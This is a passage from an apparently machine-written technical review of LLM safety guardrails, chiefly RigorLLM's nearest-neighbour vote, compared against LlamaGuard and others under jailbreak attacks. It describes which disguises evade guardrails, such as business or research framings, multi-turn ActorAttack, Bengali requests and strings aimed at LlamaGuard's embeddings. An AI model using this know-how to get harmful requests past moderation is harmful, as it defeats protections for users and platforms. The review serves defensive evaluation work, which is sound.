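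Taking the highest score instead of the mean would protect against paraphrases that lose the harmful meaning, but it would also let a single badly worded paraphrase block a harmless message. Pinneri and Louizos found a compromise in a related task, training guardrails to give all paraphrases of a reply the same score. Using the mean as the target pushed scores towards "safe" and lowered accuracy on a standard test by 0.7 points for larger guardrails and 1.3 points for smaller ones. Accuracy rose by 2.8 and 2.4 points respectively when the target moved towards the less safe scores if a few paraphrases looked unusually safe, and towards the safer scores if a few looked unusually unsafe. They did not test this rule for combining scores when a message arrives, but a neighbour vote could use a similar one.

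### What rewriting adds to RigorLLM

Yuan and colleagues tested RigorLLM without its rewritten inputs on 1,551 prompts from OpenAI's moderation dataset.

| System | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| RigorLLM | 0.791 | 0.841 |
| RigorLLM without rewritten inputs | 0.723 | 0.832 |
| LlamaGuard alone | 0.738 | 0.816 |

Without rewriting, F1 fell by 0.068 but AUPRC by only 0.009, so rewriting barely improved how the system ranks messages. Much of the gain in F1 may have come from scores moving relative to the threshold. The extra third that the printed formula adds would shift scores in this way if the software contains the same mistake. Choosing the best threshold separately for each version would show how much of the gain remains.

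The test also removed rewriting from both of RigorLLM's classifiers at once, so it doesn't show what averaging does for the neighbour vote alone.

The results on disguised prompts are even less informative. RigorLLM detected 99% to 100% of harmful prompts under each of four attacks, with and without rewriting, so the test had no room to show a benefit from rewriting.

With three rewritten inputs, RigorLLM took 1.02 seconds per prompt on one graphics processor. It took 0.96 seconds without the neighbour vote, so the vote added only 0.06 seconds. Generating the rewritten text probably takes much of the remaining time, and both classifiers must then process four texts instead of one. A platform with a million messages a day would need about 12 of these processors running around the clock if each handled one message at a time.

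O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (*Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, 2024) give better evidence that rewriting can help a text classifier. They averaged the predictions of BERT, a small language model trained to detect toxic comments, over each comment and four rewritten versions. On three unfamiliar datasets, paraphrasing raised average accuracy from 53.9% to 64.7%, while inserting random words instead lowered it to 53.1%. Falcon, a much larger classifier, gained nothing from paraphrasing.

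The improvement largely stopped after two rewritten versions. The variance formula predicts a similar levelling-off when errors are correlated. With ρ = 0.8, the variance of the average is 0.87σ² for three copies and 0.84σ² for five.

O'Brien and colleagues also asked the rewriting model to imitate BERT's training examples. This raised accuracy to 61.1%, but only because the system flagged fewer non-toxic comments by mistake. It did not catch more toxic ones. On a dataset of adversarial comments, most of them toxic, this method's accuracy was about 52%, compared with 63% for paraphrasing.

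A platform that can afford to run the rewriting model might do better to have it classify the messages directly. In the same experiments, the rewriting model reached 71.8% on the unfamiliar comments when prompted to classify them itself, more than BERT achieved with any rewriting. On familiar comments, BERT with paraphrases did better, reaching 90.6% compared with 76.3% for the rewriting model.

To save money, O'Brien and colleagues also tried rewriting only the texts on which BERT was uncertain. When they rewrote in the style of the training examples, this reduced the share of toxicity inputs that were rewritten to 66.5%, and accuracy fell from 61.1% to 58.3%. Rewriting selectively is risky against attackers, because a disguise that lowers the neighbour probability to 0.05 makes the classifier confidently wrong, and the system would never rewrite that message.

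### Averaging over altered images

Image classifiers have used the same idea for longer, under the name test-time augmentation. The system flips, crops or enlarges a picture, classifies every version and averages the predictions. According to *StableTTA* (2026), this often adds no more than two percentage points of accuracy, while ten crops take ten times the computation.

Averaging can raise overall accuracy slightly while introducing many new mistakes. In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) averaged predictions over 30 versions of each image. For one network on ImageNet, slightly more than a third of the labels that changed became wrong. Cropping favours labels for small objects and parts of objects, so the label for a picture of a palace changed to "dome". A summary that keeps only one part of a message could change a moderation decision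 for the same reason.

Shanmugam and colleagues reduced these errors by using labelled images to learn a weight for each kind of alteration, which raised accuracy by up to 2.5%. A platform could learn weights for paraphrases and summaries too. But weights learned on ordinary messages may work poorly on disguised ones, and attackers can switch to a disguise that survives the most heavily weighted kind of rewriting.

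Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, found much larger losses on small medical images. Averaging over 50 altered versions reduced accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of network and dataset, in the worst case from 87.0% to 55.4%. Using a single altered version reduced accuracy even more, and adding versions recovered only part of the loss. Medeiros concludes that the alterations caused a systematic error, which averaging cannot remove. The networks were trained on unaltered images of only 28 by 28 pixels, so even mild changes made the images unlike their training data.

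Including the original image helped when there were few altered versions. For one network, it reduced the loss from 37.0 to 8.6 points with one altered version. The benefit faded from about ten versions, because the original then had little weight. RigorLLM also includes the original input. With three rewritten inputs, the original has a quarter of the weight, but adding more paraphrases would reduce that share.

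Training can reduce the need for averaging. Botev, Bauer and De (2022), in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, compared networks trained to classify every altered version correctly with networks trained to get only the average prediction right. One network reached 79.3% accuracy on ImageNet with the first method and 76.6% with the second. Averaging during use still added about two points. For a neighbour vote, the nearest equivalent is contrastive training on paraphrases. A platform can also store paraphrases of its labelled examples, which requires no training and lets it rewrite the collection instead of every incoming message.

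### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is a method that turns voting over altered copies into a guarantee. In its standard form for images, the system adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common label. If a noisy copy receives that label with probability p > 1/2, no change to the image smaller than

ν · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here ν is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With ν = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed radius is 0.32. The calculation works because moving an image moves all its possible noisy copies by the same amount, so the overlap between the old copies and the new ones is known exactly.

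*Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues, 2021) describes how averaging a classifier's predictions over every possible altered copy of an input, weighted by each copy's probability, can make the classifier ignore the alterations completely. For this to make a vote ignore disguises, a plain threat and its disguised version would have to produce the same rewritten inputs with the same probabilities. Paraphrasing does not guarantee this. If the disguised version states a research purpose and the language model keeps it, the rewrites will differ from those of the plain threat, which states no such purpose.

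A weaker condition would be enough for a guarantee, namely that the plain and disguised messages have similar probability distributions of rewritten inputs. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of texts. Since neighbour probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the expected neighbour probability can change by at most this distance. If the plain message's expected probability is 0.65 and the threshold is 0.5, the verdict will not change as long as the distance is below 0.15. But no one can check this for every disguise, and two messages with the same meaning may share hardly any paraphrases, which puts the distance close to 1. The certificate against false stored examples avoided this difficulty because each false entry could replace only one vote, whereas one changed word can affect every paraphrase.

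Three rewritten inputs would also be far too few for a certificate, because their average only roughly estimates the expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, requires 738 independent samples to estimate that value to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that take images and text, but leaves open what distribution of "noisy prompts" could replace Gaussian noise. SmoothLLM, the best-known attempt for text, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in several copies of a prompt, rather than paraphrasing it, and combines the chatbot's responses (*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, 2025). The defender therefore knows the noise distribution exactly.

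SmoothLLM's certificate needs a further assumption, that an adversarial string always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two chatbots and found that attacks became less successful gradually instead of stopping at some k. For GCG strings on Llama 2, the success rate after k random replacements was about

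0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

The attack's success rate falls below 5% when k = 6 characters of the string are changed, but never below 1.3%. They therefore assume only that a string with at least k changed characters succeeds with probability at most ε. In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of which belong to the string, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy of the prompt. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, each copy defeats the attack with probability at least about 0.93. They recommend ten copies to block the attack at least 95% of the time.

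Correlation limits this guarantee as well. The new assumption must hold for each string, but the measured success rate is an average over many strings. If one string in 20 survived every random change and the others always failed, the average would be 5%, but no number of copies would stop that one string. An attacker could look for such strings. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who can't adapt to the random changes, and they leave changes of meaning to future work.

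In the tests by Ji and colleagues, replacing random characters stopped every GCG string but only about half of the readable disguises. Replacing characters could also harm a neighbour vote, since even a single typo can move a short message's embedding a long way. A threat with a tenth of its characters replaced might end up far from the stored threats. Adding Gaussian noise to the embedding instead would allow a proper robustness certificate, but it would cover only movements of the embedding, not changes of wording.

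## Detection results on disguised harmful content

No robustness certificate covers free rewording of a message, so evidence for the neighbour vote has to come from tests. In RigorLLM's tests, the vote caught nearly every disguised request, including many that LlamaGuard missed. But the disguises were made to fool other models, and the tests included no disguised harmless messages.

### Combining the vote with a language model

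By its last step, RigorLLM has two lists of category probabilities for a message, one from the neighbour vote and one from LlamaGuard. Equation 9 in the paper by Yuan and colleagues combines them with a fixed weight α between 0 and 1:

p(c) = α · p_knn(c) + (1 − α) · p_llm(c).

RigorLLM predicts the category c with the highest p(c). To classify a message only as safe or unsafe, it adds up p(c) over the harmful categories and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

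These two rules can give different results. If the combined probabilities are 0.3 for fraud, 0.3 for malware and 0.4 for harmless, the most likely single category is "harmless", but the harmful total is 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 blocks the message. Adding up the harmful probabilities helps when a disguised message has neighbours in several harmful categories.

The weight α determines whether one classifier can overrule the other. If an attack reduces LlamaGuard's probability of harm to zero, a unanimous vote for "harmful" gives a total of α. With a threshold of 0.5, the vote can block the message only if α is above 0.5. But the same weight would let a unanimous vote block a harmless message to which LlamaGuard correctly assigns zero probability of harm.

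Yuan and colleagues chose α and k by grid search, trying many combinations and keeping the one that performed best. They don't say which data they used for the search. If it included the test prompts, the reported scores are probably somewhat too high.

### Results under four attacks

The attack test used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. Three of the attacks each added a single GCG string to all 100 requests. Two of these strings came from earlier research and targeted the language models Vicuna and Guanaco, and Yuan and colleagues made the third to fool Vicuna. The fourth attack, AutoDAN, produced a separate disguise for each request to fool Llama 2.

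The table gives detection rates. NeMo Guardrails, from NVIDIA, uses a language model to judge the prompt. Perspective, from Google, scores text for toxicity. Its threshold is set to 0.2 here because it caught almost nothing at its default of 0.5.

| System | No disguise | GCG string 1 | GCG string 2 | GCG string 3 | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.2 | 38% | 72% | 51% | 8% | 0% |
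| NeMo Guardrails | 94% | 47% | 54% | 64% | 66% |
| LlamaGuard | 84% | 79% | 70% | 78% | 65% |
| RigorLLM | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| RigorLLM without the neighbour vote | not reported | 81% | 75% | 79% | 72% |
| RigorLLM without LlamaGuard's verdict | not reported | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| RigorLLM without the safe suffix | not reported | 96% | 96% | 98% | 100% |

The neighbour vote accounts for most of RigorLLM's advantage. Without it, the system is LlamaGuard with a safe suffix and rewritten inputs, and these additions raised LlamaGuard's detection rate by only one to seven percentage points. Removing either LlamaGuard's verdict or the rewritten inputs made no difference.

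The version without LlamaGuard's verdict still uses LlamaGuard's internal vectors as embeddings, so this result doesn't show that a vote using embeddings from an ordinary text encoder would do as well.

If the 100 requests were a random sample of all harmful requests, a perfect score would show with 95% confidence only that the true detection rate is at least 97%. The uncertainty about the disguises is greater, because the three GCG columns test only three strings, and a fourth could move all 100 embeddings in a different direction.

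### Strings made for other models

None of the four attacks targeted LlamaGuard or the neighbour vote. In *R2-Guard*, Kang and Li (2024) found that LlamaGuard detected 60% to 71% of AdvBench requests with strings made for other language models, but only 36% with a string made for LlamaGuard. Li also worked on RigorLLM.

A string made to fool LlamaGuard would be a harder test for RigorLLM because it acts on the network that produces the embeddings. The string might still fail against RigorLLM, because it can change LlamaGuard's answer without moving the embedding away from its harmful neighbours, as in the example of criminal planning. Yuan and colleagues didn't test this and leave adaptive attacks to future work. Deep kNN had also resisted many attacks until Sitawarin and Wagner designed one that accounted for its neighbours.

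Catching appended strings is also weak evidence that a classifier will catch reworded requests. R2-Guard, which combines scores for different kinds of harm using logical rules instead of neighbours, detected every request with any of the four strings made for other models. It detected 97% when Kang and Li made a string to fool a smaller copy of it. But its detection rate fell to about 58% under PAIR and 37% under TAP, which also uses a language model to rewrite requests. Some of the undetected requests may be harmless, because rewriting can remove the harm, for example by changing a gun to a water gun. RigorLLM's main tests included neither attack.

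### False alarms on disguised harmless messages

The attack test contained only harmful requests, so a classifier that flagged every message would have scored 100%. A classifier that flagged every message containing gibberish would also have scored 100% on the GCG columns. This is a real possibility, because adding the first string to the same requests raised Perspective's detection rate at the low threshold from 38% to 72%. The string itself must have raised the toxicity scores.

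Yuan and colleagues could have checked for this by adding the same strings to harmless prompts. If RigorLLM passed a recipe request and blocked a bomb request with the same string added to both, its vote would depend on the request. Without that comparison, RigorLLM's false-positive rate under attack is unknown.

Another reason to doubt the results is that a vote among the stored examples could score well by separating commands from trivia questions. The main harmless examples are 1,000 trivia questions from HotpotQA and 80 prompts from MT-bench, a test for chatbots. The 330 examples from the main harmful collection are instructions, and so are most AdvBench requests. The classifiers in *False Sense of Security* similarly flagged harmless prompts that had the grammar of harmful ones. But RigorLLM's collection also includes samples from two moderation datasets, which may supply some harmless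 commands.

RigorLLM does not simply flag every command, or it would have done much worse on ordinary chatbot prompts. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, it had an F1 of 0.749 on 223 toxic and 777 harmless prompts. With that score, it could have wrongly flagged at most 149 harmless prompts (19%), and only if it caught every toxic one. The true rate may be much lower, but it can't be calculated from F1 alone.

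### Results on ordinary moderation data

RigorLLM's advantage was much smaller on undisguised content. Yuan and colleagues tested this on 1,551 prompts from OpenAI's moderation dataset, 522 of them harmful, and the 1,000 ToxicChat prompts.

| System | AUPRC, OpenAI dataset | AUPRC, ToxicChat | F1, OpenAI dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RigorLLM | 0.841 | 0.869 | 0.791 | 0.749 |
| LlamaGuard | 0.816 | 0.798 | 0.738 | 0.609 |
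| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.836 | 0.716 | 0.765 | 0.221 |
| Perspective | 0.757 | 0.636 | 0.695 | 0.267 |
| NeMo Guardrails | not reported | not reported | 0.579 | 0.513 |

On the OpenAI dataset, the neighbour vote without LlamaGuard's verdict had an AUPRC of 0.813 and an F1 of 0.731, slightly below LlamaGuard alone. Adding the vote to the rest of RigorLLM raised AUPRC by only 0.006, from 0.835 to 0.841, and F1 by 0.026, from 0.765 to 0.791. In the attack test, it raised detection by 19 to 28 percentage points. Removing the safe suffix hardly changed AUPRC or F1 on the OpenAI dataset.

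The larger gain on ToxicChat may come partly from the stored examples. RigorLLM's collection included up to 1,000 records from ToxicChat's training data, but only 129 from the OpenAI dataset. The test prompts were different but came from the same sources, so a new prompt was likely to have relevant neighbours. LlamaGuard had no such examples. On the OpenAI dataset, OpenAI's service had an advantage because its developers had trained it on similar data with the same categories of harm.

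The F1 scores also depend heavily on the thresholds. OpenAI's service ranked ToxicChat prompts fairly well, with an AUPRC of 0.716, but its F1 was only 0.221 because few toxic prompts reached the default threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold would have narrowed the F1 gap with RigorLLM. AUPRC is the fairer comparison, and RigorLLM's was higher than LlamaGuard's by 0.025 on one dataset and 0.071 on the other.

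### Neighbours that inform a language model

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderation system from Meta that retrieves the two nearest safe and the two nearest unsafe examples for each prompt. A fine-tuned language model, Llama 3 8B, takes the prompt as input along with the examples, their labels and short explanations, and classifies the prompt. The system doesn't use a vote among the four examples, which would always be a tie.

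The researchers automatically altered test prompts in eight ways and compared Class-RAG with the same language model fine-tuned to work without neighbours. The table gives AUPRC on two test sets, one similar to the training data and one less similar.

| Alteration | Similar, no neighbours | Similar, Class-RAG | Less similar, no neighbours | Less similar, Class-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
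| Capital letters | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Punctuation inside words | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Extra spaces | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Merged words | 0.905 | 0.927 | 0.917 | 0.895 |
| Split words | 0.881 | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.874 |
| Inserted text | 0.877 | 0.920 | 0.886 | 0.889 |
| Typos | 0.811 | 0.877 | 0.825 | 0.839 |
| Lookalike characters | 0.697 | 0.805 | 0.709 | 0.780 |

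Neighbours helped most with lookalike characters, the alteration that hurt both systems most. On the less similar test set, however, neighbours worsened results for merged and split words, and the average gain over the eight alterations was less than 0.01. With an older encoder trained for moderation, Class-RAG's average on that test set was slightly below that of the model without neighbours.

A test on unfamiliar data shows what happens when the collection lacks relevant examples. The dataset, I2P++, mixes unsafe prompts for image generators with ordinary photo captions. Chen and colleagues report the following averages over the original and altered prompts:

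| Neighbours shown to the language model | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.303 |
| Four, from the original collection | 0.235 |
| Four, after adding 212 new examples | 0.501 |
| Four, after adding 850 new examples | 0.577 |
| Four, after adding 1,691 new examples | 0.677 |
| Eight, after adding 1,691 new examples | 0.721 |

Irrelevant neighbours produced a lower score than no neighbours, while relevant ones more than doubled the score. The new examples came from separate portions of I2P++ and one other test dataset, so they were unusually relevant. They may also have helped the model recognise photo captions, which made up all the safe prompts. Even with all the new examples, punctuation inside words reduced AUPRC from 0.791 to 0.318.

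Chen and colleagues also reversed the label of every stored example and removed the explanations. This would reverse every verdict in a two-label vote with an odd number of neighbours. In Class-RAG it changed the verdict on more than 99% of the safe prompts but only 12% of the unsafe ones. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training. A disguise that brought in misleading neighbours might therefore do less harm in Class-RAG than in a vote, because the language model can still recognise the threat. But a language model can also be fooled when its neighbours are right, as happened in the NeMo Guardrails example.

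### Other detectors in which neighbours decide

Reflex-Guard compares seven classifiers on the same embeddings, including a plain neighbour vote. On ordinary, undisguised test prompts, the vote had the lowest detection rate of the seven, at 86%, but the highest precision, at 96.3%, just ahead of gradient boosting at 95.2%. The vote used k = 5 and a threshold of 0.25, so if all neighbours counted equally, it needed only two harmful neighbours to flag a prompt. The 14% of harmful prompts it missed must then have had at least four harmless neighbours each.

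Reflex-Guard's results on disguised prompts all come from gradient boosting, so they don't apply to the nearest-neighbour vote. Ahmed and colleagues also didn't test against an attacker who knew the encoder or the classifier.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The precision, detection rate and accuracy of the vote imply that about 51% of test prompts were harmful, as in the full dataset, but the test set the paper describes was 56% harmful. The scores may therefore come from a random split of all the data, which would be an easier test than the one described. The paper also reports that no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027 with gradient boosting, but a precision of 95.2% at a threshold of 0.25 means that some harmless prompts scored at least 0.25.

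*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) includes a rare independent test of a detector that relies on neighbours alone. The detector, part of WhyLabs' LangKit toolkit, compares a prompt's embedding with those of known jailbreaks. Its stored examples represent disguises, whereas RigorLLM mainly stores undisguised harmful requests. The researchers, at IBM, tested it alongside 14 other defences, including four classifiers they had trained themselves. The first test set came from the same sources as those classifiers' training data, and the second came from new sources.

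| Detector | Detection rate, first set | Detection rate, second set |
|---|---|---|
| LangKit, similarity to known jailbreaks | 40.6% | 65.4% |
| Random forest, trained on word counts | 61.8% | 39.6% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 91.7% | 74.7% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 96.3% | 91.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73.3% | 49.7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 91.6% | 94.4% |

LangKit missed more than half of the harmful prompts in the first set and about a third in the second. Its false-positive rate, calculated from the reported precision, was just under 2% in both. It did better on the second set, probably because that set included well-known role-playing jailbreaks, which are likely to resemble its stored examples. WhyLabs doesn't specify those examples, so outsiders can't check this explanation.

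The encoder needs only 91 megabytes of memory, compared with 26 gigabytes for the largest language model tested, and a platform can extend the detector by storing new jailbreaks. However, a small fine-tuned classifier such as DeBERTa was far more accurate on these prompts.

### Scores on known and new prompts

The trained classifiers in the IBM test did worse on prompts from new sources, even though those prompts weren't designed to evade them. DeBERTa's detection rate fell by only five percentage points, but its false-positive rate rose from about 0.4% to 2.9%, again calculated from the reported precision. BERT's detection rate fell by 17 points and the random forest's by 22.

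Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found much larger drops in accuracy. The study tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Most of the new prompts presented a harmful request as business, research or another plausible activity. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best guardrail on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% accuracy on those prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

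These accuracy figures exaggerate some of the drops because the two sets have different mixes of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guardrail that passed everything would have scored about 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. To correct for this, the last two columns below give detection rates estimated from each guardrail's overall accuracy on harmless prompts.

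| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated detection, public | Estimated detection, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

Nearly all of LlamaGuard 3's 26-point drop in accuracy came from the mix of prompts, but most of the drop for the three strongest guardrails was a real decline in performance. Their developers may have trained them on the public prompts or similar ones. However, the new prompts were also written to be difficult, and Young accepts that the data can't separate these explanations.

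None of these guardrails uses a neighbour vote, but the results are still relevant to RigorLLM, whose stored harmful examples and test requests all came from public collections. Business and research framings are also the kind of disguise most likely to move an embedding towards harmless examples. A platform could learn more by writing its own disguised prompts, harmful and harmless, and keeping them out of the stored collection and the search for k and α.

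Two of the guardrails in the study answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 11% and 14% of their responses, and some of those answers contained harmful content. A neighbour vote can't fail this way because it only counts labels, although the language model that produces RigorLLM's rewritten inputs might.

In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared guardrails across a wider range of attacks. The table gives detection rates for four guardrails that screen the user's prompt. DrAttack breaks a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, and ActorAttack spreads it over several turns of a conversation.

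| Attack | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG string | 61% | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 52% | 58% | 98% | 99% |
| TAP | 54% | 6% | 94% | 93% |
| DrAttack | 16% | 6% | 50% | 64% |
| Requests in Bengali | 5% | 0% | 20% | 65% |
| ActorAttack | 3% | 0.5% | 24% | 26% |

GCG and AutoDAN, the two attacks in RigorLLM's tests, were among the easiest for these guardrails to detect. WildGuard and GuardReasoner detected nearly all the prompts from both attacks without a neighbour vote, but missed about three quarters of the ActorAttack prompts. RigorLLM's near-perfect results are therefore less exceptional than they seemed in 2024 when compared with LlamaGuard's, although the two studies used different requests and disguises.

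Wang and colleagues list RigorLLM among guardrails that use nearest neighbours but didn't test it, so its detection rates on the harder attacks are unknown. An attack that adapts to its target succeeded at least 91% of the time against 11 of the 13 guardrail configurations they did test.
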